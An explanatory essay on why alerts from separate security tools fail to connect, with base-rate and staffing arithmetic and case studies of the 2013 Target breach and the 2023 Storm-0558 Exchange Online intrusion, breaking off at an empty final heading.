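# Gaps between specialised security tools, and whether closing them requires general AI

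## How gaps arise between security tools

Organisations protect their computers with many separate security tools, each watching one area, such as laptops, email or the login system. Each tool, or detector, reads one kind of data and raises an alert when something looks suspicious. An alert is a message that an event may be part of an attack. Because an intruder can cross several areas, someone or something must work out that an alert about a login and an alert about a file download concern the same person. Human analysts have long done this with the help of purpose-built software. It is unclear whether they can keep doing it or whether the job needs general AI, meaning a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability.

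### Domains, detectors and the people who read the alerts

Security tools watch five main areas, called domains. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on each endpoint, meaning a laptop or server, and records which programs start, which files they change and which connections they open. On the network, an intrusion detection system reads a copy of the traffic between machines. An email filter checks senders, links and attachments before delivery. In the identity domain, the login service records who signs in, from which address and on which device, and flags sign-ins that look unusual. Cloud services, such as file storage run by another company, log which account opened or downloaded what, and a cloud detector reads those logs.

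*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) distinguishes two detection strategies. In signature detection, someone decides in advance which behaviour is undesirable and writes a pattern for it. In anomaly detection, the tool treats whatever is unusual for a given user or machine as suspect. Signatures tend to miss attacks that nobody has described yet. Anomaly detectors can catch those, but they also flag a lot of unusual but innocent behaviour. With either strategy, a more sensitive setting catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms.

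Most large organisations send the output of these tools to a central security information and event management (SIEM) system, which stores the logs and runs rules over them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *What is SIEM?* describes a SIEM as centralising data that would otherwise be "extremely complex and scattered". The US National Security Agency (NSA), which promotes the same guidance, lists EDR tools, operating systems, network devices and cloud deployments among the sources that feed it. Extended detection and response (XDR), a newer kind of product, builds on EDR to cover several domains in one package.

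Logs collected in one place still have to be connected. A SIEM rule can do this, for instance by raising an alert if an account signs in from a new device and downloads more than a gigabyte within the hour, but someone has to think of that combination first. Roelofs, Barbaro and colleagues argue in *Finding Harmony in the Noise* (2024) that writing such rules for every possible attack is unworkable, because the attacker chooses the techniques, their order and their timing.

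A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that reads the alerts. It starts with triage, deciding whether to close each alert or pass it on for deeper investigation. Junior analysts usually do this and send the harder cases to senior colleagues. The organisation that Roelofs and colleagues studied has more than 50,000 employees, and its four detection systems raised 87,747 alerts in about six weeks of 2021. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, examines the nine-member SOC at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility in Illinois. The centre's network detector alone produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Automatic blocking can deal with about 45% of them, leaving around 13,000 a day that may need a person.

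### One intrusion, several records

In a hypothetical case, a clerk in a company's accounts department receives an email about an invoice. Its link leads to a copy of the company's login page, where she types her password and the one-time code from her phone. An intruder immediately uses both to sign in as her, looks through the company's cloud storage, and downloads the finance files that night.

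| Step | What the tool records | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:10: the clerk follows the link | Email filter: unfamiliar sender, link to a recently registered site that is on no blocklist | A new supplier |
| 09:12: she fills in the false login page | Endpoint software: a browser opened a web page | Everyday browsing |
| 09:13: the intruder signs in | Login service: correct password and code, new device, address in another city | Travel, or a new phone |
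| 11:40: the intruder opens the finance folder | Cloud log: a valid account opened 300 files that it had permission to open | Quarter-end work |
| Tuesday 02:00: the intruder copies the files | Cloud log: the same account downloaded 4 gigabytes | A backup before a trip |

The email filter and the login service might raise low-priority alerts. The endpoint software detects nothing, because the intruder worked from another computer and installed nothing on the clerk's laptop. The company's network detector has no record of the copying, because the files went from the cloud provider to the intruder without crossing the company's network.

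Each tool is working as it should. In a large company, dozens of employees do each of these things on an ordinary day, and a tool that treated every new phone as an intrusion would raise too many false alarms to be useful. The order of events on one account reveals the intrusion: a link from a stranger, a sign-in from an unfamiliar device three minutes later, then a bulk download at night. The SIEM rule quoted above would also miss it, because the download came about seventeen hours after the sign-in and the rule allows only one hour. Roelofs and colleagues give a similar example, in which an email contains suspicious words, its link leads to a site hosted alongside known phishing pages, and the user opens it outside working hours. Each of the three alerts would probably have low priority, and analysts would pass over them.

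### Four kinds of gap

A **coverage gap** is a place or action that no tool watches. In the clerk's case, the intruder's own computer is one. Yang and colleagues matched the research centre's network alerts against 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 and found that the alerts could not have revealed four of them. Account owners discovered two, and other people or tools discovered the rest. The network detector did best when attackers scanned other machines or guessed passwords after breaking in. It did badly when someone with a stolen account quietly took a few documents, partly because the centre's legitimate users log in from all over the world. The researchers had no access to the centre's endpoint alerts, so the four cases show only what network alerts could not reveal, and another tool may have covered part of that gap.

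In an **interpretation gap**, two components read the same data differently, so one accepts what the other would have refused. The classic account is *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998). A network detector reads a copy of the traffic and has to predict what the receiving computer will do with the original. The prediction can be wrong because operating systems differ in which malformed data they accept. A computer that has run out of memory also discards incoming data, and the detector cannot easily observe this. Data crosses a network in pieces, and two machines that follow different rules for reassembling them can end up with different messages. The detector then inspects a harmless message while the computer acts on a harmful one. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular network detectors of the day, and all four could be deceived in this way.

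*Overlapping data in network protocols* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) revisits the reassembly problem with three widely used detectors, Snort, Suricata and Zeek, and recent versions of the main operating systems. All three detectors still reassemble some traffic differently from the computers they protect. Snort and Suricata let users match the detector to each computer's operating system, but the available settings derive from descriptions published in 2005 and 2007. Windows and Linux have changed some of their behaviour since then, and separately maintained products stop agreeing unless somebody keeps checking that they do.

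The clerk's case as a whole is a **context gap**: each tool records a step that looks harmless alone, and nothing records the sequence.

A **hand-off gap** opens when a warning exists but doesn't reach whoever must act on it in time. Suppose a SOC analyst does find the clerk's sign-in odd on Monday afternoon and sends a ticket to the team that manages accounts. If that team doesn't read the ticket until Wednesday, the files will already be gone. In 2013, alerts went off at the American retailer Target, but nobody acted on them in time. Alert fatigue, the loss of attention caused by too many unimportant alerts, makes such failures more likely.

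These gaps need different fixes, so how much AI can help depends on the type of gap. Better reasoning over existing records can close a context gap. It helps much less with a coverage gap, where the record doesn't exist and someone has to add a sensor or turn on a log. Closing an interpretation gap requires two products to interpret data by the same rules, and closing a hand-off gap requires a person or program with the authority to act promptly, for example by locking an account.

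### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Investigating every odd sign-in is impractical because attacks are rare, and Axelsson worked out the consequences of this rarity. Suppose a company has 100,000 accounts, and let an "event" be one account's activity over one day. On a given day, an intruder controls a single account. The company has a good detector, which fires on 99% of malicious events and only 0.1% of innocent ones.

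The one malicious event yields 0.99 alerts on average. The 99,999 innocent events yield about 100. So of roughly 101 alerts that day, one is real, or about 1%. In general, if *p* is the share of events that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives

share of alerts that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

and here 0.0000099 / (0.0000099 + 0.00099999) comes to 0.0098.

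People tend to guess a much higher figure because they focus on the 99% and forget how few attacks there are. This is the base-rate fallacy in Axelsson's title. Under the same formula, raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% leaves the share of real alerts at about 1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its value raises that share to 9%.

Axelsson's example was a small installation with 100,000 events a day, two of them malicious. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 2% of its alerts would be real even if the detector caught every attack. For two thirds to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1 in 100,000. Several of the detectors whose test results he reviewed had rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than that. He expected a security officer to learn quickly to ignore a system whose alerts were mostly false, but he based this on studies of operators in power stations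 and paper mills because nobody had run the experiment in computer security.

Those detectors are long obsolete, but the research centre's recent figures look no better. Yang and colleagues could tie only 0.01% of 115 million network alerts to successful attacks. The data come from one open research network and one type of tool, so the exact figure will not carry over to a bank. Of the alerts from 2020 to 2022, at least 27% came from real attacks that failed. Another 49% were what analysts call benign triggers, where the rule worked as written but the activity it matched was legitimate. Security firms that the centre had engaged to test its defences set off 2.7 million of these. A more accurate detector would still have flagged them, because recognising them as harmless requires knowledge about the organisation, which in some cases the SOC had never written down.

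A second, equally good detector can be added in another domain, with an account investigated only if both detectors fire on it. If their errors are independent, the rates multiply. Both fire on the compromised account with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.98, and on a given innocent account with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Over 99,999 innocent accounts, that gives 0.1 false pairs a day, so the share of pairs that are real is 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.1), or about 91%. Requiring both detectors to fire reduces false alarms from about a hundred a day for each detector, where 99% of alerts are false, to about one every ten days.

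Requiring both detectors to raise an alert means missing more attacks. The loss is negligible if each detector catches 99% of attacks, but Axelsson thought 70% was more realistic. At that rate, 83% of paired alerts would still be real, but two independent detectors would both flag only 49% of attacks.

### Independent errors, and the same actor

The 91% figure also assumes independence. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, discuss the same multiplication in software engineering, where people hoped that two separately written programs, each failing once in a thousand uses, would fail together once in a million. They write that such claims are "hard to justify" and rarely if ever correct. In experiments, separately written programs failed on the same occasions far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

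Security detectors can raise false alarms together because they watch the same people. A salesman on a business trip signs in from a hotel and downloads a folder of presentations, and both the login detector and the cloud detector fire. Suppose that one in ten of the innocent accounts that set off the first detector also sets off the second. That produces 10 false pairs a day, instead of the 0.1 expected if the detectors erred independently, and the share of real pairs drops from 91% to 9%. This is still nine times the share a single detector achieves, which fits Littlewood and Strigini's finding that diverse systems brought a real gain even where their failures were correlated. They also point out that designers can do better than independence if they know where one layer of defence is weak and choose another that is strong there.

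The multiplication also requires knowing that both alerts concern the same actor. Each detector in the example raises about 101 alerts a day. If the alerts don't name the actor, the two lists form about 10,000 possible pairs, only one of which comes from the intruder.

Names are often missing or come in different forms. An email filter records addresses, endpoint software records machines, and a network detector records the numerical address assigned to a machine that day. Roelofs and colleagues grouped all alerts by employee and by day. Some of their systems did not record the employee, so the researchers inferred the person from the machine or its network address, assuming that only one person uses a given workstation in a day. That assumption is reasonable in an office but doubtful on a hospital ward. Grouping by day would also separate the last step of the clerk's intrusion from the rest,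 because the intrusion ran past midnight. At the research centre, Yang and colleagues found that some alerts about network scans did not list the machines scanned, and that the connection logs that could have identified them might already have been deleted, as the centre does periodically to save space. Investigating an attack there took 53 days on average.

Even correct grouping can only combine the alerts that tools produce. Roelofs and colleagues trained a program to judge all of an employee's alerts for the day together, and tested it in a four-day exercise in which the organisation's own staff played the attackers. The program flagged days three and four, but not the first two days, when the attackers were only looking around. The four detection systems had produced three alerts on the first day and two on the second. This small test is better evidence than the study's headline result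 of catching all 592 attacks, because nearly all of those were artificial records generated from 12 real ones.

Analysts, SIEM rules, special-purpose software and general-purpose language models can each help join the tools. An analyst can phone the clerk and ask whether she has a new phone, but cannot do that for every odd sign-in at a company with 100,000 accounts. A SIEM rule runs continuously but covers only the combinations its writer foresaw. Special-purpose software can go further, for example by tracing chains of events across programs and machines, but only within the kinds of data it was built for. A general-purpose language model, which is trained on broad text and can do many tasks but falls well short of general AI, can read records in formats that nobody prepared it for, though it may misread them. If some mix of these is enough, joining the tools is a matter of engineering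 and staffing; otherwise, defenders would have to wait for general AI.

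## Target, 2013: alarms that nobody acted on

In late 2013, criminals stole about 40 million payment card numbers from Target, a large US retailer, along with contact details for up to 70 million customers. Target's security software raised alerts before the card numbers started to leave its network. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the theft. The committee's majority staff wrote it from press reports and security firms' analyses before Target had finished its own investigation, so parts of the account rely on unnamed sources. The "kill chain" is a framework from the defence company Lockheed Martin that divides an intrusion into seven steps. The attacker has to complete all seven, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them.

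### From a contractor's login to the tills

At least two months before the theft, attackers emailed malware to Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania, and stole the login that Fazio used on Target's network for billing, contracts and project management. Fazio reportedly protected its computers with the free version of an anti-malware program, which does not monitor a machine continuously. Target's own detectors did not cover this first step because it happened on another company's computers.

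The attackers entered Target's network on 12 November. According to a former Target manager, the company rarely asked minor contractors for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. The staff report mentions no alert about the login, which would have looked in the records like a supplier signing in to send an invoice.

In March 2014 Target still could not explain how the intruders had got from there to the tills. Outside analysts suspected that the intruders had used a default account belonging to an IT management product from BMC Software. The Senate staff point out that a contractor's account appearing in an unrelated part of the network would have worried an analyst, but they doubt the attackers were still using it by then. A built-in maintenance account is much harder to spot because it routinely moves between machines.

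Between 15 and 28 November the attackers tested their malware on a small number of tills, and by 30 November it was running on most of Target's tills. The malware copied card details from a till's memory, where they were briefly unencrypted after the customer swiped. Around 28 November, Target's Symantec antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on one of the company's servers.

On 30 November the attackers installed a second program, disguised as a BMC product, to carry the stolen data out through the firewall. This set off FireEye, a malware detection system that Target had started installing six months earlier. FireEye flagged the same server as Symantec did, and raised urgent alerts each time the attackers installed or updated the program, including two updates around midnight on 2 December. It also decoded the addresses of the outside servers that would receive the data.

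The attackers began moving data out of Target's network on 2 December. Over two weeks they transferred 11 gigabytes, unencrypted, and only between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably to blend in with busy daytime traffic. Target had tools for detecting confidential data leaving its network, but the staff report mentions no alert from them. On 12 December the US Justice Department told Target about suspicious activity on cards used in its stores. The company found the malware on 15 December and removed it from nearly all its tills that day.

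### The warning that stopped in Minneapolis

The Senate staff say little about who received the alerts. Riley, Elgin and colleagues (2014) report in *Bloomberg Businessweek* that Target had a team in Bangalore that monitored its computers around the clock and was supposed to notify the security operations centre in Minneapolis of anything suspicious. On Saturday 30 November, the Bangalore team received a FireEye alert and passed it on, but the Minneapolis centre did not react.

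It is less clear whether the later alerts got that far. Reuters' *Target missed early alert of credit card data breach* (2014) reports that the Bangalore team also found the alerts of 2 December. But the original sentence, which the credit-union association NAFCU quotes, says only that Target found them while going through its logs. That may have been weeks later.

The main failure was therefore a hand-off gap. Two products from different makers had flagged the same server within about three days, and a simple rule that compares server names could have paired their alerts. Even without that rule, the analysts in Bangalore recognised the FireEye alert as important, but the warning did not reach anyone who would take the server off the network. If somebody had disconnected it on 30 November, the attackers would already have captured card numbers but, according to the *Businessweek* account,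 would not yet have begun sending them out.

FireEye could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's team had not enabled that setting. Doing so might have closed the gap without further human or machine judgement. However, software that deletes automatically will sometimes remove a legitimate program, which a retailer has good reason to fear on the weekend after Thanksgiving.

### What remains disputed

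Target's account of what happened in Minneapolis differs from *Businessweek*'s. On the day the staff report came out, John Mulligan, the company's chief financial officer, testified that he believed some of the intruders' activity had reached the SOC and that its staff had evaluated it (Senate Commerce Committee, *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches*, 2015). He said Target was asking whether different judgements would have led to a different outcome.

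If Mulligan was right, someone on Target's security staff in Minneapolis looked at a real warning and wrongly decided it could wait. He did not say which alerts the staff had evaluated. In *Businessweek*'s account, nobody responded to the warning. A better explanation of the alert might have prevented an error of judgement, while a lack of response calls for a rule that someone must reply. The *Businessweek* reporters spoke to more than ten former Target employees and eight people with knowledge of the hack, but the Star Tribune, a Minneapolis newspaper, noted that they quoted mostly unnamed sources.

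The two sides also disagreed about whether Target had properly isolated its sensitive systems. The Senate staff thought it had not, because the attackers had moved from a billing system to the tills. Mulligan replied that assessors had certified the network in September 2013 and that their checks had included this separation. But he could not explain how the intruders had got past it.

Jay Rockefeller, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, asked who at Target had been ultimately responsible for data security. Mulligan told the committee that several teams had shared the work and reported to several executives. Nobody who testified linked this arrangement to the missed alerts. But a junior analyst will want someone senior to approve disconnecting a server in the busiest shopping season, and divided responsibility makes that person harder to find.

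### Were the analysts overloaded?

The Senate Commerce Committee staff suggest that analysts in Minneapolis might have dismissed the FireEye alert as a false alarm if the system went off frequently, since the alert had the generic name "malware.binary". The staff had no figures on how often the system went off.

According to Mulligan, Target's systems logged more than a billion activities on an average day, from employee sign-ins to virus removals, and software narrowed these to a few hundred events for the SOC's analysts. The analysts opened dozens of cases a day for further assessment. At that rate, the FireEye alerts of 30 November to 3 December arrived among roughly a thousand other events. *Businessweek*'s reporters, who already knew which alerts mattered, thought the FireEye alerts should have been impossible to miss.

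Much of the evidence that overload is a general problem comes from asking analysts about it. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) studied how SOC staff regard the alarms they handle. They concluded that alarms analysts can interpret would reduce burnout and speed up response. Their interviews recorded perceptions, so the percentage in the title is not a measured error rate.

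A vendor survey from the same year, which Security Magazine summarised, found that 62% of respondents blamed alert fatigue for some of their staff turnover. Respondents with ten or more cloud security tools were 67% more likely to receive over 1,000 alerts a day than those with five or fewer. This comparison can't show that the tools cause the overload, because large companies probably have both more tools and more alerts. Vendors also have an interest in reporting alert fatigue, since they sell products to reduce it.

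Other researchers doubt that false alarms do much harm. For *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed SOC managers and analysts and found that the two groups disagreed about their centres' problems. According to a later review, the researchers also argued that false positives did not significantly affect how the centres operated. None of these studies tested this directly by timing analysts under different workloads.

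### Watching analysts at work

If overload were the whole explanation, analysts with short queues should have little trouble connecting related alerts. Working with a commercial SOC that monitors a European university and many smaller companies, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) observed people in roughly that position for *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*. Five interns, each with about three months' experience, investigated 80 alerts each while thinking aloud. Two interns examined each of the 200 alerts, for a total of 400 investigations.

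Real attacks are rare, so the researchers replayed traffic from ten attacks into the SOC's sensors. This produced 22 of the 200 alerts. The other 178 came from the SOC's normal work and did not need escalating. In each session, an analyst worked through 20 alerts, including every alert from one of the attacks.

The analysts looked up what the affected machine had been doing in 97% of investigations. They considered other alerts, either earlier instances of the same alert or different ones from around the same time, in only 48% of all investigations and 50% of those involving attack alerts. Analysts mentioned only once that an alert belonged to an attack they had already investigated. Others may have noticed without saying so, but this is a poor result for unaided correlation, given that the related alerts were all in a set of 20.

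The SOC's own procedures probably contributed, since junior analysts were told to escalate alerts one at a time and not in groups. The analysts also relied heavily on memory. They often remarked that an alert was common, but they searched the records only once to see how often an alert had occurred.

Kersten and colleagues changed this by adding a simple panel to the SIEM screen that listed the kinds of information an analyst should gather. The panel also ran ready-made searches for an alert's history and for other alerts involving the same addresses. Four new interns used it on 18 of the original alerts and considered related alerts in 89% of their investigations. They took a median of 5.5 actions to investigate an attack alert, compared with 8 in the first experiment. The groups were tiny and worked a year apart, but the improvement came from a checklist and some stored queries, neither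 of which requires general AI.

To hand off an alert, analysts also have to explain it to someone else. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested this with 12 full-time analysts at another European SOC in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* The analysts examined six cases from their own systems, which involved more than 30,000 logged events. They had to decide whether each alarm was true or false and write down why.

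Participants made the right decision 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Those with more expertise or self-confidence did not give better explanations. Some participants complained of missing information even though they had all the necessary tools. The study covers a single SOC, and the researchers do not generalise from it. In a search of 257 documents, they found only one earlier study of whether SOC analysts could correctly explain their decisions, and it had four participants.

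Closing a harmless alert for the wrong reason does no immediate damage, but a wrong or vague reason matters more when the alert is real and a colleague in another city has to decide whether to act on it. Public accounts of the Target breach do not describe what the analysts in Bangalore wrote to their colleagues in Minneapolis. If the message contained little beyond "malware.binary", the Minneapolis analysts would have had to reassemble the evidence themselves before they could justify interrupting anything.

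### How many analysts would it take?

A simple calculation gives a sense of when overload becomes unavoidable. If a SOC receives *N* alerts a day, software closes a share *a* of them, each remaining alert takes *m* minutes, and an analyst has *W* minutes a day for triage, then

analysts needed = *N*(1 − *a*)*m* / *W*

The table sets *W* at 360 minutes, or six hours of triage in an eight-hour day. It uses 300 events a day for Target, in line with Mulligan's "few hundred". For the research centre that Yang and colleagues measured, it uses 24,000 a day, the low end of the centre's range. The minutes per alert are assumptions.

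| Alerts a day | Closed by software | Left for people | Analysts at 1 minute each | At 5 minutes | At 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (Target) | none | 300 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| 24,000 (research centre) | 45% | 13,200 | 37 | 183 | 367 |
| 24,000 | 90% | 2,400 | 6.7 | 33 | 67 |
| 24,000 | 99% | 240 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 6.7 |

On these assumptions, Target needed about eight analysts on duty over the day, even at ten minutes per event. If they also opened 40 cases and spent an hour on each, it would need about seven more. Covering all seven days with analysts who each work five raises the number of staff needed by 40%, to about 21, which a company with nearly 1,800 stores and security teams on two continents could afford. The volume that Mulligan described therefore does not by itself make a missed alert inevitable, though Target has not published its staffing and may have had too few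 analysts on duty that Saturday.

The research centre is in a different position. If the nine members of its SOC did nothing but triage, they would have less than 15 seconds for each alert left after automatic blocking. The centre can't realistically hire enough people to review every alert, so it has to let software deal with most of them or leave most unread.

Raising the share of alerts closed automatically from 90% to 99% reduces the staff needed by as much as cutting the time per alert from ten minutes to one. That reduction depends on the software choosing the right alerts to close, because another 2,160 a day would close without a person seeing them. About 0.01% of the centre's alerts were linked to a successful attack, so software that picked the extra alerts at random would close one of these roughly every five days. Whoever sets the threshold has to know which kinds of alert are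 safe to close, which is easier for some kinds than for others.

### Alerts that are correct but harmless

Benign triggers, which made up about half of the alerts that Yang and colleagues examined, may be the easiest to close. In a typical case used by Moosmann and colleagues, a server ran a scheduled scan for weak points in the company's network and set off 15 alerts, with 2,034 logged events behind them, in four hours. An analyst who knows what that server does can dismiss all 15 at once, but to anyone else they look like signs of an intruder exploring the network.

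The company's asset database, an inventory of its machines and their purposes, already contained the answer. A rule that checks the inventory before raising a scan alert would keep this alert from reaching analysts each time the scan runs. If half of the 13,200 alerts left at the research centre were of this kind, such rules would cut the staff needed, at five minutes per alert, from 183 to 92. An AI system that made analysts twice as fast would reduce staffing by the same amount, but the SOC would have to keep running it on alerts that the rules would have prevented.

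This is a strong argument for tuning the detectors before buying AI or hiring more people. Kersten and colleagues make a compatible suggestion based on their experiments, which is to automate the simple alerts, such as those about scans, and give analysts more help with alerts that point to real attacks. Those alerts took twice as many steps to investigate.

Each exemption added during tuning reduces false alarms but leaves a small coverage gap, because a rule that ignores the scanning server also ignores an intruder who takes it over. Exemptions also go out of date as machines change roles, and somebody has to maintain the inventory. Researchers disagree about whether a benign trigger counts as a false positive, so a SOC's false-alarm rate may not be comparable with a published one.

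Target's FireEye alerts correctly flagged harmful activity, so sensible tuning would not have removed them. Fewer distractions might have made them stand out, and a better explanation from the Bangalore team might have made them more convincing. But someone in Minneapolis would still have needed the authority to disconnect a server on a holiday weekend.

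## Microsoft Exchange Online, 2023: a forged login and a rule written by analysts

Ten years after the Target breach, analysts at the US State Department followed up a much weaker warning than the one Target received. On 16 June 2023 they reported unusual access to the department's mailboxes to Microsoft, which hosts them on its Exchange Online service. By then intruders had been reading Exchange Online customers' mail for about a month, and Microsoft had not noticed. Microsoft calls the intruders Storm-0558 and believes they gather intelligence for China.

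The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector specialists, spoke to 20 organisations. Much of its account of events inside Microsoft comes from the company's briefings.

The intruders read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. Microsoft (2023) first estimated about 25 organisations. The victims included the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

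Microsoft dates the first access to 15 May, and the Board dates its end to 24 June, 40 days later. Elsewhere the Board says access to some mailboxes lasted at least six weeks. It also heard that the intrusion may have begun before 15 May, because Microsoft based that date on logs it normally kept for 30 days.

### Tokens and signing keys

When someone signs in to an online mail service, an identity service checks the password and any one-time code, then issues a token, a short piece of data that identifies the user. The browser sends the token with every later request so that the user doesn't have to sign in again. To prevent forgery, the identity service adds a digital signature to the token, computed with a secret number called a signing key. Other servers can check the signature with a matching public key, but they can't use that key to create signatures. Sophos' *Microsoft hit by Storm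 season* calls the signature a "seal of validity".

With this arrangement, the mail server doesn't need to keep a list of every current token. But anyone who steals the signing key can make a token for any user the key covers, without a password or a code. In the earlier example of the clerk, the login service recorded a new device in another city, but a forged token involves no sign-in, so the login service has nothing unusual to flag.

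Storm-0558 had stolen a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail addresses. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft and had not confirmed any of them when the Board finished its review. In September 2023 the company said that the key had most probably leaked in a crash dump, a snapshot of a failed program's memory, and that the group could have reached the dump through an engineer's account it had taken over in 2021. Six months later Microsoft added a correction saying it had found no crash dump containing the key. It had no logs of the theft either, so this first step was a coverage gap.

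The key should also have been useless by 2023, because Microsoft had intended to retire it in March 2021. But the company still replaced its consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them that year after the manual process contributed to a major outage. Microsoft also had no alert for old keys, though one would have required little more than comparing each key's age with a limit.

### Why business mail accepted a consumer key

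Microsoft ran two identity systems. The consumer system was more than 20 years old, and the newer one, now called Entra ID, served businesses and governments. Each had its own signing keys, which were supposed to work only for its own accounts.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how the separation failed. Customers wanted applications that accepted both kinds of account, so in September 2018 the company began publishing both sets of public keys in one place. Its documentation told developers to check a key's scope (which accounts it was valid for) as well as the signature, but the code library Microsoft supplied for the purpose checked only the signature.

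In 2022 the mail system's developers switched to the shared list of keys. They assumed the library also checked each key's scope, so they added no check of their own. When a token signed with the consumer key arrived with a request for a government mailbox, the library verified the signature and the mail system opened the mailbox, but neither checked whether the key was valid for that account.

This is an interpretation gap. The library's approval meant that one of the listed keys had signed the token, but the mail developers took it to mean that the holder was entitled to open the mailbox. Both identity systems were issuing tokens to their own users as expected, and the signature check worked as designed. A routine test to confirm that the mail system refused a consumer token for a business account would have exposed the mistake.

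Microsoft attributes the error to the developers' assumption, while the Board faults the company for not updating its libraries to tell the two kinds of key apart. Microsoft has since changed the libraries to check the scope automatically, so developers no longer have to remember to do it.

### The State Department's rule

Exchange Online can record a MailItemsAccessed event whenever a person or program opens messages in a mailbox. Office 365 for IT Pros (2023), a guide for administrators, calls access by anyone other than the owner a good indication that something is wrong. The event identifies the application that opened the messages.

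State's analysts drew on three years of dealing with suspicious mailbox access to write their own rules for this log. They listed every application that opened mailboxes in the department and recorded how each one normally behaved. One rule, named "Big Yellow Taxi", alerted analysts when activity departed from that pattern, such as when an application that didn't normally read the department's mail started reading it.

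The rule's writers had chosen to monitor the opening of mail rather than keys or tokens. The intruders could not skip this step, because they needed to read the mail to spy on its owners. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later imitated the intrusion with its own tokens and concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving these log entries. CISA's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), written with the FBI, adds that neither agency knew of any other log that would have revealed the activity.

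State's SOC noticed anomalies on Thursday 15 June and saw several Big Yellow Taxi alerts the next day. The alerts were easy to dismiss because the rule had raised false alarms before and the activity could have passed for normal. The analysts rated the event as moderate but still contacted Microsoft that Friday and kept investigating through a holiday weekend. They saw that the mailboxes belonged to staff supporting the Secretary of State's upcoming trip to Beijing, which made espionage far more likely. Mail logs don't contain this kind of knowledge about the department.

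By 19 June they had confirmed that intruders had entered six accounts, and they eventually found 13. State told the FBI that the intrusion had begun on 13 June. If that is right, its analysts noticed it within about two days, which is very fast for one by a foreign intelligence service.

But they couldn't end it themselves, because only Microsoft could cancel the key. Microsoft first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or infected devices. According to the Board, Microsoft realised only on 26 June that someone was forging tokens, although the Board also dates the cancellation of the key to 24 June. Finding the other victims then became much easier, because no legitimate system was still signing tokens with the 2016 key. Every token with its signature was therefore a forgery, and Microsoft could search its logs for them.

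### What the other victims could see

In June 2023 Microsoft supplied the MailItemsAccessed log only to customers with its most expensive licences. The State Department had bought one, but few, if any, of the other victims had.

| Organisation | Had the mail-access log? | How it learned of the intrusion | Could it examine earlier activity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | Yes | Its own rule, 15–16 June | Yes |
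| Commerce Department | No | Microsoft told it on 23 June | Only from partial records that Microsoft shared |
| British victims | No | Microsoft told the first on 19 June | No independent check of Microsoft's findings |
| Microsoft | Had internal logs of its own | State told it on 16 June | Yes for the mailboxes, no for the theft of the key |

Microsoft initially told the Commerce Department that the group had stolen its data on 21 June. Records later showed access from 6 June, 17 days before Commerce heard of the intrusion. Microsoft immediately turned on the better logging for Commerce, but it could not supply logs for the missing weeks because it had never collected them. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre suspected, on Microsoft's early advice, that the group was stealing tokens from phones. It spent two days gathering victims' devices, which proved unrelated to the intrusion.

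The case is good evidence for the value of human analysts. With a simple rule, a careful team caught a capable intelligence service that the provider had missed, without needing AI. The team also had to decide that a moderate alert with an innocent explanation deserved a phone call on a Friday, which is the kind of judgement people often say software lacks.

Twenty-one other organisations did not catch the group, though not necessarily because their analysts were worse. Without the log, Commerce's staff could not have written State's rule however skilled they were, and an AI system in their place would have lacked the same records. The log alone would not have been enough either. The Board heard that few organisations examined this very large log in detail, and that smaller ones would struggle to. State had the money for the licence, three years of relevant experience and staff available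 over a holiday. A defence that needs all of these will protect few organisations, and in this case the others depended on one team's decision not to close an alert.

Microsoft's failure is harder to excuse, because it had records that its customers lacked. The Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The remedies it lists are mostly ordinary engineering. One is for the identity service to record each token it issues, so that the server can look the token up when someone uses it and reject a forged one, which has no entry. This connects the identity domain to the email domain with a database query, and it would have worked even with the scope check missing. Google rebuilt its identity system to rely on such tokens as far as possible after a 2009 intrusion that Google's analysts link to the same group. The method doesn't work for outside companies'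 services that rely on a cloud provider's logins.

Microsoft knew who the victims were and warned them by text message, email and pop-up, but the warnings to individuals often failed at this hand-off. Years of phishing had taught people to distrust such messages, and some took them for spam. Don Bacon, a US congressman, thought an email advising him to change his password looked fraudulent. He changed the password anyway, without using the link, but learned that someone had broken into his account only when the FBI told him a month later. The FBI ended up contacting every account owner it could identify.

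### Logging and keys since 2023

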